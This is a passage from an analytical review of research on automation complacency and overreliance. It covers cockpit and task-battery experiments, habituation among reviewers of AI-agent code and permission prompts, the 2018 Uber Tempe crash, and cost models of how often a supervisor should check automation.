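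Suppose a user has made 50 clean checks and then finds a failure. If they began with no idea of the failure rate, as though they had seen one success and one failure, a simple method of learning gives an estimate of 1/52 (1.9%) before the failure and 2/53 (3.8%) after it. The estimate roughly doubles, so they have a good reason to check more. A person with a premature commitment would treat the failure as a fluke, or wouldn't connect it with their opinion of the system. The two people could behave identically during the clean run, so a decline in checking while nothing goes wrong is poor evidence of commitment, much weaker than what people do after they notice a failure.

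### Five or twenty correct diagnoses

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested the two loops in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When the system developed a fault, an alarm came on and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. The students could have the aid carry out the repair at once, or first check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading was hidden until clicked and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded which ones each student had opened.

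The researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. The aid gave two groups five correct diagnoses over half an hour and then a wrong one, and gave the other two groups 20 correct diagnoses over two hours before the wrong one. In each pair, one group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. The researchers told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody would know when the session was about to end.

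Trust changed much as the model predicts. Students who worked for two hours without an early failure had fairly high trust in the aid after training, and their trust rose further over the first three blocks. The wrong diagnosis at the end pushed it slightly below its starting level. Students who saw the aid fail at the start lost trust sharply and regained it slowly, without reaching the other group's level.

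Among the students who had seen no early failure, trust rose as the successes accumulated, but checking did not change significantly from block to block. These students opened 92.0% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4%, and their share did not change significantly either. The first group therefore skipped about three times as many necessary readings.

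Nor did a longer run of successes lead more students to accept the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, with no earlier failure | Accepted it, after an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Seeing an early failure significantly reduced these errors, from 9 of 44 students to 2 of 44. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, the errors were less common after 20 successes than after five, which is the opposite of what the first feedback loop predicts. But the groups were small. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the 15 extra successes on these students runs from 37 percentage points fewer errors to 10 points more, so a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected.

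The students may also have become less suspicious before the measurements began, since they had trained with the aid and already trusted it. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that 20 diagnoses in an afternoon are a poor substitute for years of work with the same equipment.

The log could also fail to show a loss of attention. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped readings they needed. The other five had opened all the readings they needed, but when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. Uneventful use might therefore make people take in less of what they look at without reducing the number of clicks. A drop in the total number of clicks can also be mistaken for carelessness when people have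 become more efficient. In an earlier experiment reported in the same paper, students opened fewer readings over time, but they mainly gave up readings that were useful without being necessary.

Students who saw an early failure kept checking nearly everything for two hours, even as their trust recovered. Manzey and colleagues conclude that failures set off a much stronger loop than successes do. Ordinary learning would produce the same imbalance, because people learn far more from a single failure of an aid they expect to be right than from another success.

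The students who first saw the aid fail after 20 successes provide a better test of premature commitment. They had the best opportunity to form a fixed favourable opinion, yet their trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis. They had been told to expect more blocks, but the session ended there, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have started to check more.

### Experience with AI agents

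Software developers now produce records of how they supervise automation over months of real work. Many of them use AI agents, which are programs built on language models that write code and run commands by themselves. Before an agent's code is added to a project, a person usually reviews it as a "pull request", a proposed set of changes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during seven months of 2025. Overall, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

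Reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient toward everyone. Yu and colleagues report that approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects over the period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found no clear trend for human code, which would also rule out general leniency, but it draws on the same data about agents and so is not an independent replication.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who had only learned that the agents were good would have approved more while inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. Instead, those whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a comment usually points out a problem, so a reviewer who inspects good code thoroughly will also approve more and comment less. Developers updated all the agents during 2025, so the code may have improved,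 but the researchers had no measure of its quality. The reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% stayed the same. The typical time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that was probably waiting time, and a reviewer with a growing backlog might inspect less closely without becoming less suspicious.

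An experiment by the AI company Anthropic avoids the problem of unknown quality because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers used the agent on a coding task, and partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

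This is the clearest sign that people look less closely after a run of harmless requests, but it has other possible explanations. Testers get tired, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the beginning. They were also working in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaced most of these prompts with an automated check.

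The company also reports that its actual users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of complacency, since most of the commands are presumably safe and someone who read every one carefully might approve just as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so whatever they have learned from harmless prompts doesn't extend to everything the agent does.

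*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than other developers. In the 2010 model, failures that people notice should make them more careful, but hearing about an incident is different from suffering one. People who use agents most also probably hear about more incidents and have more approval prompts to get through.

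Other data from Claude Code suggest that experienced users are less likely to approve the agent's actions but more likely to interrupt it. New users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), an article about an Anthropic study. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

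If a good record only made people stop paying attention, interruptions should become rarer, but they increased. These users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their time. Some of the increase may also come from how the prompts work, since a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while one who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt it. The rise in automatic approval may not all come from trust either. Anthropic notes, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the default setting requires approval of each action, so part of the change may reflect users setting up the product as they prefer once they know it. Those who kept using it for hundreds of sessions had also presumably had a better experience than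 those who gave up.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) calls the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

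The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements with each switch. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for a second. Uber's engineers had designed this delay in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start acting to prevent the collision.

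The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode since training, and Uber's test vehicles had driven it about 50,000 times in all. If a fatal collision happens once in 50,000 runs, an operator with 73 runs has about a 1 in 700 chance of having experienced one. One death is far too little evidence to establish the true rate, but even if the rate were ten times as high, nearly every operator would have had no such collision to learn from.

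Those 73 runs were probably not all uneventful, because the system was still in development. On the night of the crash, about 19 minutes before the impact, it alerted the operator that it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. In the 2010 model, noticing a problem like this should increase attention. But the system had given a warning, and the operator had dealt with the problem easily. An operator could learn from such events to expect a warning when they need to take over, but the warning before the collision came only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

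The details of the trip fit learned carelessness well. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road, but nothing happened that time. In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times.

The operator's employer, Uber, hadn't imposed any consequences either. It prohibited phone use and had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The operator had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. If the operator had also used a phone on earlier trips, nothing that happened on the road or at work had discouraged it.

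However, the NTSB's account of the operator's glances covers only the final trip, so it can't show whether the operator watched the road less closely over successive runs, as the feedback loop predicts. People also watch videos on their phones while driving ordinary cars, so automation may not explain the operator's inattention. The NTSB also named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes of partly automated cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. But a driver's inattention just before a crash doesn't show whether that driver was more attentive when the car was new.

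Recordings from the operator's earlier runs could have shown whether the glances got longer, but even a clear increase would have had more than one possible cause. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting two operators in each car. One had watched the road while the other took notes on the system, and the NTSB thought the second operator had also helped remind the first what the job was. An operator who looked at a phone more often after that change might have done so because of lower suspicion of the automation, or simply because there was no longer a colleague in the next seat.

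## From low suspicion to too little checking

If low suspicion leads people to check automation too little, people who think well of automation should check it less often and miss more of its failures. Studies using questionnaires and trust ratings give this prediction modest support at best. It is also hard to say how little checking is too little, because someone who rarely checks a very reliable machine may be using their time well.

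### Questionnaires about automation

Singh and colleagues measured complacency potential, which they linked to premature cognitive commitment, with a questionnaire called the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. They began with 100 statements, which four readers cut to 16, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues. Other descriptions list 20 items, probably because they include filler questions that don't affect the score.

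Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. One statement is that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, and another is that depositing money at a cash machine feels safer than giving it to a teller. Singh and colleagues analysed the answers of 139 people and found that the statements fell into four groups, or factors, which they named confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

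Merritt and colleagues could not reproduce these factors with 475 online respondents, though they used only 12 of the statements. The answers didn't fit a single underlying attitude either. In three of the four groups of statements, a person's answer to one statement poorly predicted their answers to the others. Many researchers add all the answers together anyway, so it isn't clear what a high total means.

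The original evidence that the scale predicts monitoring is its correlation with detection in the 1993 experiment (r = −0.42). That correlation held only among high scorers and could easily be chance. If attitude affects monitoring, high scorers should also monitor differently from low scorers, whose attitudes differ most from theirs.

In 2001 Prinzel and colleagues tested the scale on 40 undergraduates, who monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand in two 40-minute sessions. According to *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), high scorers did worse at monitoring, as the theory predicts, but they also did worse at steering. If they had neglected monitoring because they trusted the automation, they should have had more time for steering.

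The students' scores also correlated with how easily they got bored (r = 0.60) and with their answers to a questionnaire on everyday absent-mindedness (r = 0.71). The second correlation means that the two questionnaires shared about half of their variation. The high scorers may therefore have been people whose attention wanders from everything, whatever they think of machines. The link between opinions about cash machines and absent-mindedness is surprising, and such a strong correlation in 40 people needs a replication.

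Merritt and colleagues wrote a new scale with ten statements about automation in general, partly because the old one mentioned technologies that few people still use, such as video recorders. Five statements are about using automation to lighten a workload, and five are about monitoring it, for example "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". The researchers asked respondents to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. People who thought monitoring less worthwhile said they would do less of it (r = −0.38). Neither the older scale (r = −0.08) nor the statements about workload (r = −0.07) predicted how often people said they would monitor.

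This is a weak test of whether an attitude predicts behaviour, because participants only said how much they would monitor and did no actual monitoring. People who have just called monitoring a waste of time are unlikely to say they would do a lot of it. Merritt and colleagues recommend repeating the test with eye tracking.

Scores on the older scale had almost no relation to people's views on monitoring (r = 0.05). Someone can like automation and still think it needs watching, so a favourable attitude toward automation in general doesn't seem to lead to neglect. On average, respondents agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance, but they were neutral about whether automation usually needs much attention while it is running.

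### Confidence in one's own monitoring

Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular task, predicted monitoring much better in the experiment Prinzel reported in 2002. Thirty people, most of them pilots or student pilots, first watched pairs of lines on a screen for half an hour and pressed a key whenever the lines were slightly taller than usual. Prinzel then measured how confident they were about this kind of task and divided them into a more confident half and a less confident half, which had done equally well on the line task. When they later used the task battery, only the less confident people whose automation had constant reliability were significantly worse at monitoring.

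On average, the more confident half scored 0.89 on A′, which combines hits and false alarms, and the less confident half scored 0.74. The formula for A′ implies that the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 78 percentage points in the more confident half and by 48 in the less confident half. Prinzel had expected people who doubted themselves to trust the automation more and so become complacent. But the published results include no ratings of trust in the automation, and people who expect to do badly at monitoring may put less effort into it.

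Participants could also hand the steering over to automation. When the tasks were hard, 87% of the less confident half did so, and none of the more confident half did. According to Prinzel, the less confident people monitored the gauges better than the others, who were steering by hand. Relying more on automation left them more attention for checking it. Willingness to hand work to a machine is therefore a poor sign of whether someone will neglect to check one.

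### Trust in the automation itself

Ratings of trust in a particular device are closer to the attitude Langer's idea requires than general opinions about automation are. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson collected such ratings when they repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 people. Participants rated their trust out of ten after each half-hour session, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The paper appeared in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, proceedings that Dennis Vincenzi edited in 2004.

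People whose automation was constantly good caught fewer failures than any other group. Unlike in 1993, people whose automation was constantly poor did about as well as those whose automation alternated. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so they provided no evidence that constant, good automation worsened monitoring by raising trust. But with only six people in each group, the test had about a 30% chance of detecting a difference.

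Across all participants, those who trusted the automation more caught fewer failures (r = −0.39) and went longer between looks at the gauges (r = 0.34). Trust could therefore account for roughly 15% of the variation in detection. Even this is uncertain, because each person rated their trust four times and the researchers seem to have treated each rating as a separate observation. With one observation for each of the 24 people, a correlation of −0.39 would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

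Bailey (2004) reported a clearer pattern from two experiments in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching an automated display for failures. Their trust rose with the automation's reliability, and their monitoring got worse as their trust rose. When the automation was highly reliable, their monitoring also kept getting worse with experience. The experiments were part of a line of work that Bailey and Mark Scerbo published in 2007.

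Since trust and reliability rose together, it is hard to tell which of them affected monitoring. People who use more reliable automation also have fewer failures to find, which by itself tends to lower detection. Bailey also found that the complexity of the monitoring task was one of the most important influences, and that people did worse on more demanding displays. Low suspicion doesn't explain that very well, because a demanding display takes more effort to check but is no more trustworthy than a simple one.

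### Competition for attention

People may also neglect automation because they are busy with other tasks. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that when manual and automated tasks compete for attention, people tend to favour the manual ones. They added that this may be rational, particularly if the automation is very reliable.

Christopher Wickens's model of attention offers one explanation for this. In the model, where people look depends on how noticeable something is, how much effort it takes to look at it, how often they expect something to happen there, and how much it matters (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023, *Expectancy or Salience?*). In the task battery, good automation leaves a participant only two inconspicuous failures to catch in ten minutes, while the circle needs constant correction. Even a participant who knew exactly how reliable the automation was would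 look mostly at the circle.

Low suspicion could make the neglect worse, for example by making a failure seem less likely than it is. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to change people's suspicion without changing their workload or the automation. They could tell half the participants about an accident that similar automation caused, then compare how often the two groups looked at the gauges.

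Eye tracking shows that people who miss failures often haven't been looking. According to a summary by Merritt and colleagues, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that air traffic controllers who missed an automated aid's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task than controllers who caught them. In the task battery, Bagheri and Jamieson found that people with constantly good automation went longer between looks at the gauges than any other group, and that longer gaps correlated with fewer detections (r = −0.57). Parasuraman and colleagues had seen no such systematic difference in 1993, but they had only watched participants informally on video.

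These results are better evidence that reduced checking leads to missed failures than that low suspicion leads to reduced checking. Part of the correlation may also arise because a controller who notices something wrong will probably look at it for longer.

Looking at the right place isn't always enough to catch a failure. Like Singh and colleagues, Duley and colleagues (1997) put the gauges in the centre of the screen, in view of participants as they steered, and found that people still missed failures. An eye tracker would record a look at the gauges even if the participant was thinking only about the joystick.

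### Effort or mindlessness

For Langer, a mindless person relies on an old impression. Many vigilance researchers instead think that people miss signals because the effort of watching gradually uses up their mental resources. Grier, Warm and colleagues, including Parasuraman, tested this view in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), ten years after Parasuraman applied Langer's idea to automation.

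Sixty-four students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds they saw a picture of a part for a fifth of a second. One part in twenty was defective, with one dot slightly too far from the centre. Half of the students pressed a key when they saw a defect. The other half pressed it for every good part and did nothing when they saw a defect. Ian Robertson and colleagues had devised this second version to make people respond mindlessly.

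Detection declined over the session in both groups, yet both rated the task as very demanding. The students were also distressed afterwards and reported more worries about their own performance than when they started. If they had stopped making an effort, they should have found the task easy, and those with Robertson's version should have found it easiest.

Grier and colleagues conclude that missed signals reflect effort and not mindlessness, but their evidence is mixed. Students who watched for defects rated their task as much more demanding than students who sorted playing cards did. However, the inspection took fifty minutes and the card sorting took four, and almost any task is more tiring after fifty minutes. The inspectors also felt less engaged with their task than the card sorters, as one would expect if their attention had drifted. And because they rated the whole session at the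 end, a high rating could have come from a student who worked hard for most of it but still had lapses.

The study also tested a different kind of mindlessness from Langer's. Robertson and colleagues use the term to mean withdrawing effort from a task, whereas in Langer's theory people can work hard while relying on a view they never questioned. The inspectors also worked without automation, so they had no chance to form a premature commitment to it.

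Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person who misses a failure has stopped trying. Grier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which absent-minded people did as well as others on an ordinary vigilance task but found it more demanding. If Prinzel's high scorers on the complacency questionnaire were mainly absent-minded, they could have been just as suspicious as everyone else but run out of mental resources while doing three tasks at once.

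### When a missed failure is not complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. As Bagheri and Jamieson explain, even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some signals. Before calling someone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would check (the normative checking rate) and then show that the person checked less often. Moray later distinguished complacent monitoring from "sceptical" monitoring (checking too much) and "eutectic" monitoring (checking the right amount). In 2008, Bahner and colleagues compared people's checking with a norm and found that it fell short.

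The detection rates from the 1993 experiment illustrate the problem. A failure in the task battery lasts ten seconds. If a participant looks at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least 10, and always notices a shifted pointer, the chance of catching a particular failure is

10 / T

An operator who looked every 30 seconds would therefore catch 33% of the failures, as the constant group did. One who looked every 12 seconds would catch about 83%, close to the alternating group's 82%, but would need 30 more looks in each ten-minute block. Those extra looks would catch about one more failure per block with good automation, which leaves two failures per block, and three or four more with poor automation, which leaves seven.

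Neglecting the good automation isn't obviously wrong, since catching one failure may not be worth 30 looks, especially when people also have to steer a circle. Neglecting the poor automation is harder to defend. People neglected both in the 1993 study, but in Bagheri and Jamieson's replication they neglected only the good automation, as one would expect if people check when checking is worthwhile.

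### The sampling theorem

One possible norm comes from signal processing. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, anyone who wants to reconstruct a changing signal must sample it at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats. The frequency of that component is the signal's bandwidth, W, measured in hertz (cycles per second), so the longest acceptable gap between looks is

1 / (2W)

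If the fastest component of a signal has a frequency of 0.05 Hz, it completes a cycle every 20 seconds. Someone watching the signal on a dial therefore needs to look twice per cycle, or every 10 seconds.

John Senders applied the theorem to people watching dials in the 1950s and 1960s. Participants had to respond whenever any pointer crossed a threshold, and they looked more often at the dials whose pointers moved faster. According to the theorem, each additional hertz of bandwidth should have added two looks per second, but in Senders's data it added only about 0.64.

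Nobody could have looked at the dials as often as required. Senders's six dials had bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, which add up to 1.2 Hz, so a participant would have had to look 2.4 times per second. Even an experienced operator needs about half a second for each look, which allows only about two per second.

Eisma and colleagues showed that people also rely on peripheral vision. They had 33 students watch six dials with the same bandwidths, sometimes in full view and sometimes through a small window that followed their gaze and hid the other dials. The students noticed 47% of the threshold crossings in full view and 31% through the window. They were also much worse at giving the faster dials more attention through the window. In full view, the movement of a fast pointer probably drew their eyes to it, at least in part. A count of direct looks would then underestimate how much they were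 monitoring.

The theorem has a more basic limitation as a norm for checking automation, because a supervisor usually wants to know whether something has failed and doesn't need to reconstruct every movement of a pointer. A sudden failure also has no fixed bandwidth, so what matters is how long it lasts before it does damage or disappears. In the task battery, the ten-second limit between looks comes from the program's reset of the gauge, not from bandwidth. The theorem also leaves out the time and effort a look takes and the consequences of missing something.

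### Weighing the cost of a check

A supervisor who wants to keep the total expected cost as low as possible should check when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the automation has failed, d is the chance that a check would find the failure, L is the loss if the supervisor misses it, and c is the cost of checking. The table applies this rule to an imaginary control panel that costs $1 of the supervisor's time to check.

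| Situation | p | d | L | p × d × L | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $4.50 | Yes |
| Panel ten times as reliable | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $0.45 | No |
| The reliable panel, with a risk of explosion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | $5 million | $45 | Yes |
| Ordinary panel, with a careless look | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $50,000 | $0.50 | No |

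The rule partly supports Moray and Inagaki. More reliable automation deserves fewer checks if everything else is equal, but people tend to use very reliable automation where a failure would be disastrous. The last row shows that a cursory check can be a waste of time even when a proper check would be worthwhile.

The chance of a failure also depends on how long ago the supervisor last checked. If the ordinary panel fails once in 10,000 hours on average, then an hour after the last check p is 1 in 10,000 and another check is worth $4.50. After 13 minutes it is worth about $1, so checking more often than that would cost more than it saved. How much longer the supervisor can wait depends on how soon a failure does damage.

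A supervisor seldom knows p. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and finds nothing wrong in 500 checks might reasonably put the chance of failure next time at about 1 in 500. For the panel with a $50,000 loss, another check is then worth about $90. If the manufacturer has reliable evidence that the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the same check is worth 45 cents. A low checking rate can therefore be right for the machine even if the supervisor's own experience doesn't justify checking so rarely. A check is also worth a little more than the rule implies, because it helps the supervisor estimate p.

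The person who has to do the checking may not be the one harmed if the automation fails. An operator who stops watching the road avoids some boredom, but a pedestrian may be injured as a result. The amount of checking that is rational for the operator can therefore be far too little for everyone else.

### Comparing people with an ideal operator

Bagheri and Jamieson worked out a normative checking rate for the task battery in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assumed that a person can look at one of the three task windows each second. If x, y and z are the numbers of looks per second at the gauges, the steering and the fuel, then

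x + y + z ≤ 1

Each task has an error score between 0 and 1. For the gauges, it is the share of failures that the person misses. For the other two tasks, it is the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel level is outside its limits. The researchers measured how looking affects these scores by having a few people look at one window at a time, in step with a metronome. The ideal operator chooses the x, y and z that minimize the sum of the three scores.

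By this calculation, the ideal operator looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, at the steering every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The rates are almost the same for good and poor automation. Bagheri and Jamieson use them as a reference point because real participants also have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard.

The ideal rate hardly depends on reliability because of how the researchers defined the cost. Missing both failures in a block with good automation counts as much as missing all seven in a block with poor automation. This follows from telling participants that the three tasks were equally important, but it leaves out the main reason to check good automation less, which is that a failure is three and a half times as likely with the poor automation. The model therefore can't show whether it would be rational to relax when automation is reliable.

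When the researchers applied the model to their earlier eye-tracking data, every group fell short of the ideal except the one whose automation alternated and started out poor. Participants generally looked too little at the steering and too much at the fuel, which has no obvious connection to complacency. People with constantly good automation had the least efficient strategy and looked at the gauges too rarely, while those with alternating automation came close to the ideal on that task.

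The group with constantly good automation looked at the gauges less and less often over the first three ten-minute blocks, then more often again. By the eighth block, they were monitoring the gauges about as efficiently as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that they had not been complacent, because complacency should get worse the longer someone works with reliable automation.

This conclusion is too strong if complacency just means checking less than the norm, because by the researchers' own standard the group did that for about an hour. The recovery is a bigger problem for premature cognitive commitment, which should have kept these people from reconsidering their view of the automation. However, the evidence for the recovery comes from six people, and in the 2004 analysis the groups did not differ significantly in how their gaps between looks changed over time, so the apparent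 recovery could be chance.

If it was real, these participants' self-doubt may explain it. They had the least confidence in their own monitoring, though the difference between groups fell just short of statistical significance. They knew that the automation was imperfect, found few failures and never learned whether they had missed any, so they may have begun to suspect that they were missing some. In Prinzel's experiment, low confidence went with worse monitoring, but people stated their confidence before they used the automation.

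Even after these participants were looking at the gauges about as often as the others, they still caught fewer failures. They may have had too little practice at spotting shifted pointers, or may have looked without taking in what the gauges showed.

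## Overreliance when the automation is wrong

Overreliance means depending on automation more than its performance warrants. Checking the automation too rarely does no harm until it fails. A missed failure is good evidence of overreliance only if similar people catch the same problem when they have no automation or no other tasks. Several studies include such a comparison, and in most of them people did worse with a mistaken aid than without one. Low suspicion of the aid is only one possible reason.

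### One failure in a session

In the 1993 experiment with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, even the good automation failed twice every ten minutes. No airline would accept that failure rate, which may limit how well the results apply to real cockpits. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested automation that failed only once in a session. About half of the people who were also steering and managing fuel caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. People who only monitored the gauges did better.

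The objection would be serious if frequent failures had caused the poor monitoring, perhaps because participants came to see failures as routine and stopped bothering with them. But that can't explain why people missed the only failure they ever met. Half of them did catch it, though, which is no worse than the 33% of failures caught in 1993 by people whose automation had constant reliability. The two experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but they give no sign that monitoring keeps getting worse as failures get rarer. One failure in a session is also far more frequent than one in 10 million hours, and people in an experiment presumably expect something to happen.

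Missing the failure half the time doesn't require much neglect either. If it lasted ten seconds, as failures did in the 1993 study, someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would have an even chance of catching it. They would look 90 times in half an hour, with only one failure to find. Uneventful use may lower suspicion, which would explain the lower detection late in the session, but the vigilance decrement would explain it too.

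### Automation bias

The battery's automation could only fail silently. Many other aids tell people what is wrong or what to do, so people can also make commission errors by following bad advice. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s for using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of airline pilots with colleagues, describes this as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and counts both omission and commission errors as its results.

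Overreliance overlaps with complacency. Manzey and colleagues point out that someone who follows a wrong recommendation without checking it behaves much like a supervisor who doesn't watch the gauges. Someone who checks, sees that the evidence contradicts the aid, and follows the aid anyway has a different problem, because they looked at enough information but gave it too little weight.

### Students with and without an aid

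The cleanest comparison between people with and without an automated aid comes from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator for a little over an hour, using a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving circle. They also had to respond to 100 events by pressing the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, and the other half had only the gauges and the map.

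The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students using the aid that it was not completely reliable but that the other instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
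| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | No instructions |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups faced the same events, so the results of the students without the aid show that the unannounced events were easy to notice. Wrong instructions were harder to resist. Only one student followed none of them, and 46% followed five or six.

The aid still helped the students overall. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gains and losses would have cancelled out at about 20 failures in 100 events.

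Skitka notes that people performed almost exactly as well as the aid, which was right 88% of the time. They got about five of the properly announced events wrong but dealt correctly with nearly six of the 12 on which the aid failed, and the two roughly balanced. The similar scores therefore don't show that people simply did what the aid told them.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. An inflated opinion of the aid therefore can't explain the errors of the group as a whole. Low suspicion fits the differences between students better, since those who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). But the students made these estimates afterwards, so catching wrong instructions may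 have led them to give higher estimates, rather than suspicion having helped them catch more.

A student who knew that about one in five instructions might be wrong could still fail to question the one on the screen.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the other explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered. People prefer to avoid mental effort, they work less hard when they share a task, and they tend to obey authorities, which a computer can resemble.

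The students' other results give little support to the idea that they stopped looking at the gauges to save effort. Those with the aid did not steer significantly better than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult. If they had been saving effort, they would probably have steered better or found the session easier. There was also little effort to save, because a single glance would have exposed most of the wrong instructions.

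Shared responsibility looks more promising as an explanation. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more unannounced events (r = 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (r = 0.66), which are strong correlations for a questionnaire. But a student who left the gauges to the aid would naturally agree with that statement, whatever their reason for doing so, so their agreement is closer to a description of the behaviour than to a cause.

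A follow-up experiment with 144 students compared equal numbers of one-person and two-person crews working with automation. In the two-person crews, both members were responsible for monitoring. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between the two crew sizes.

The pairs did surprisingly poorly. If each of two people independently missed 31% of the events, both would miss the same one only about 10% of the time, and a pair would miss an average of 0.6 events instead of nearly two. The events can't have been hard to see, since students without an aid almost never missed one. Perhaps each member relied on the other to watch, or both relied on the aid. But the second student also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the first could press the buttons, so the pairs may never have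 had two people watching full-time.

### A false fire warning

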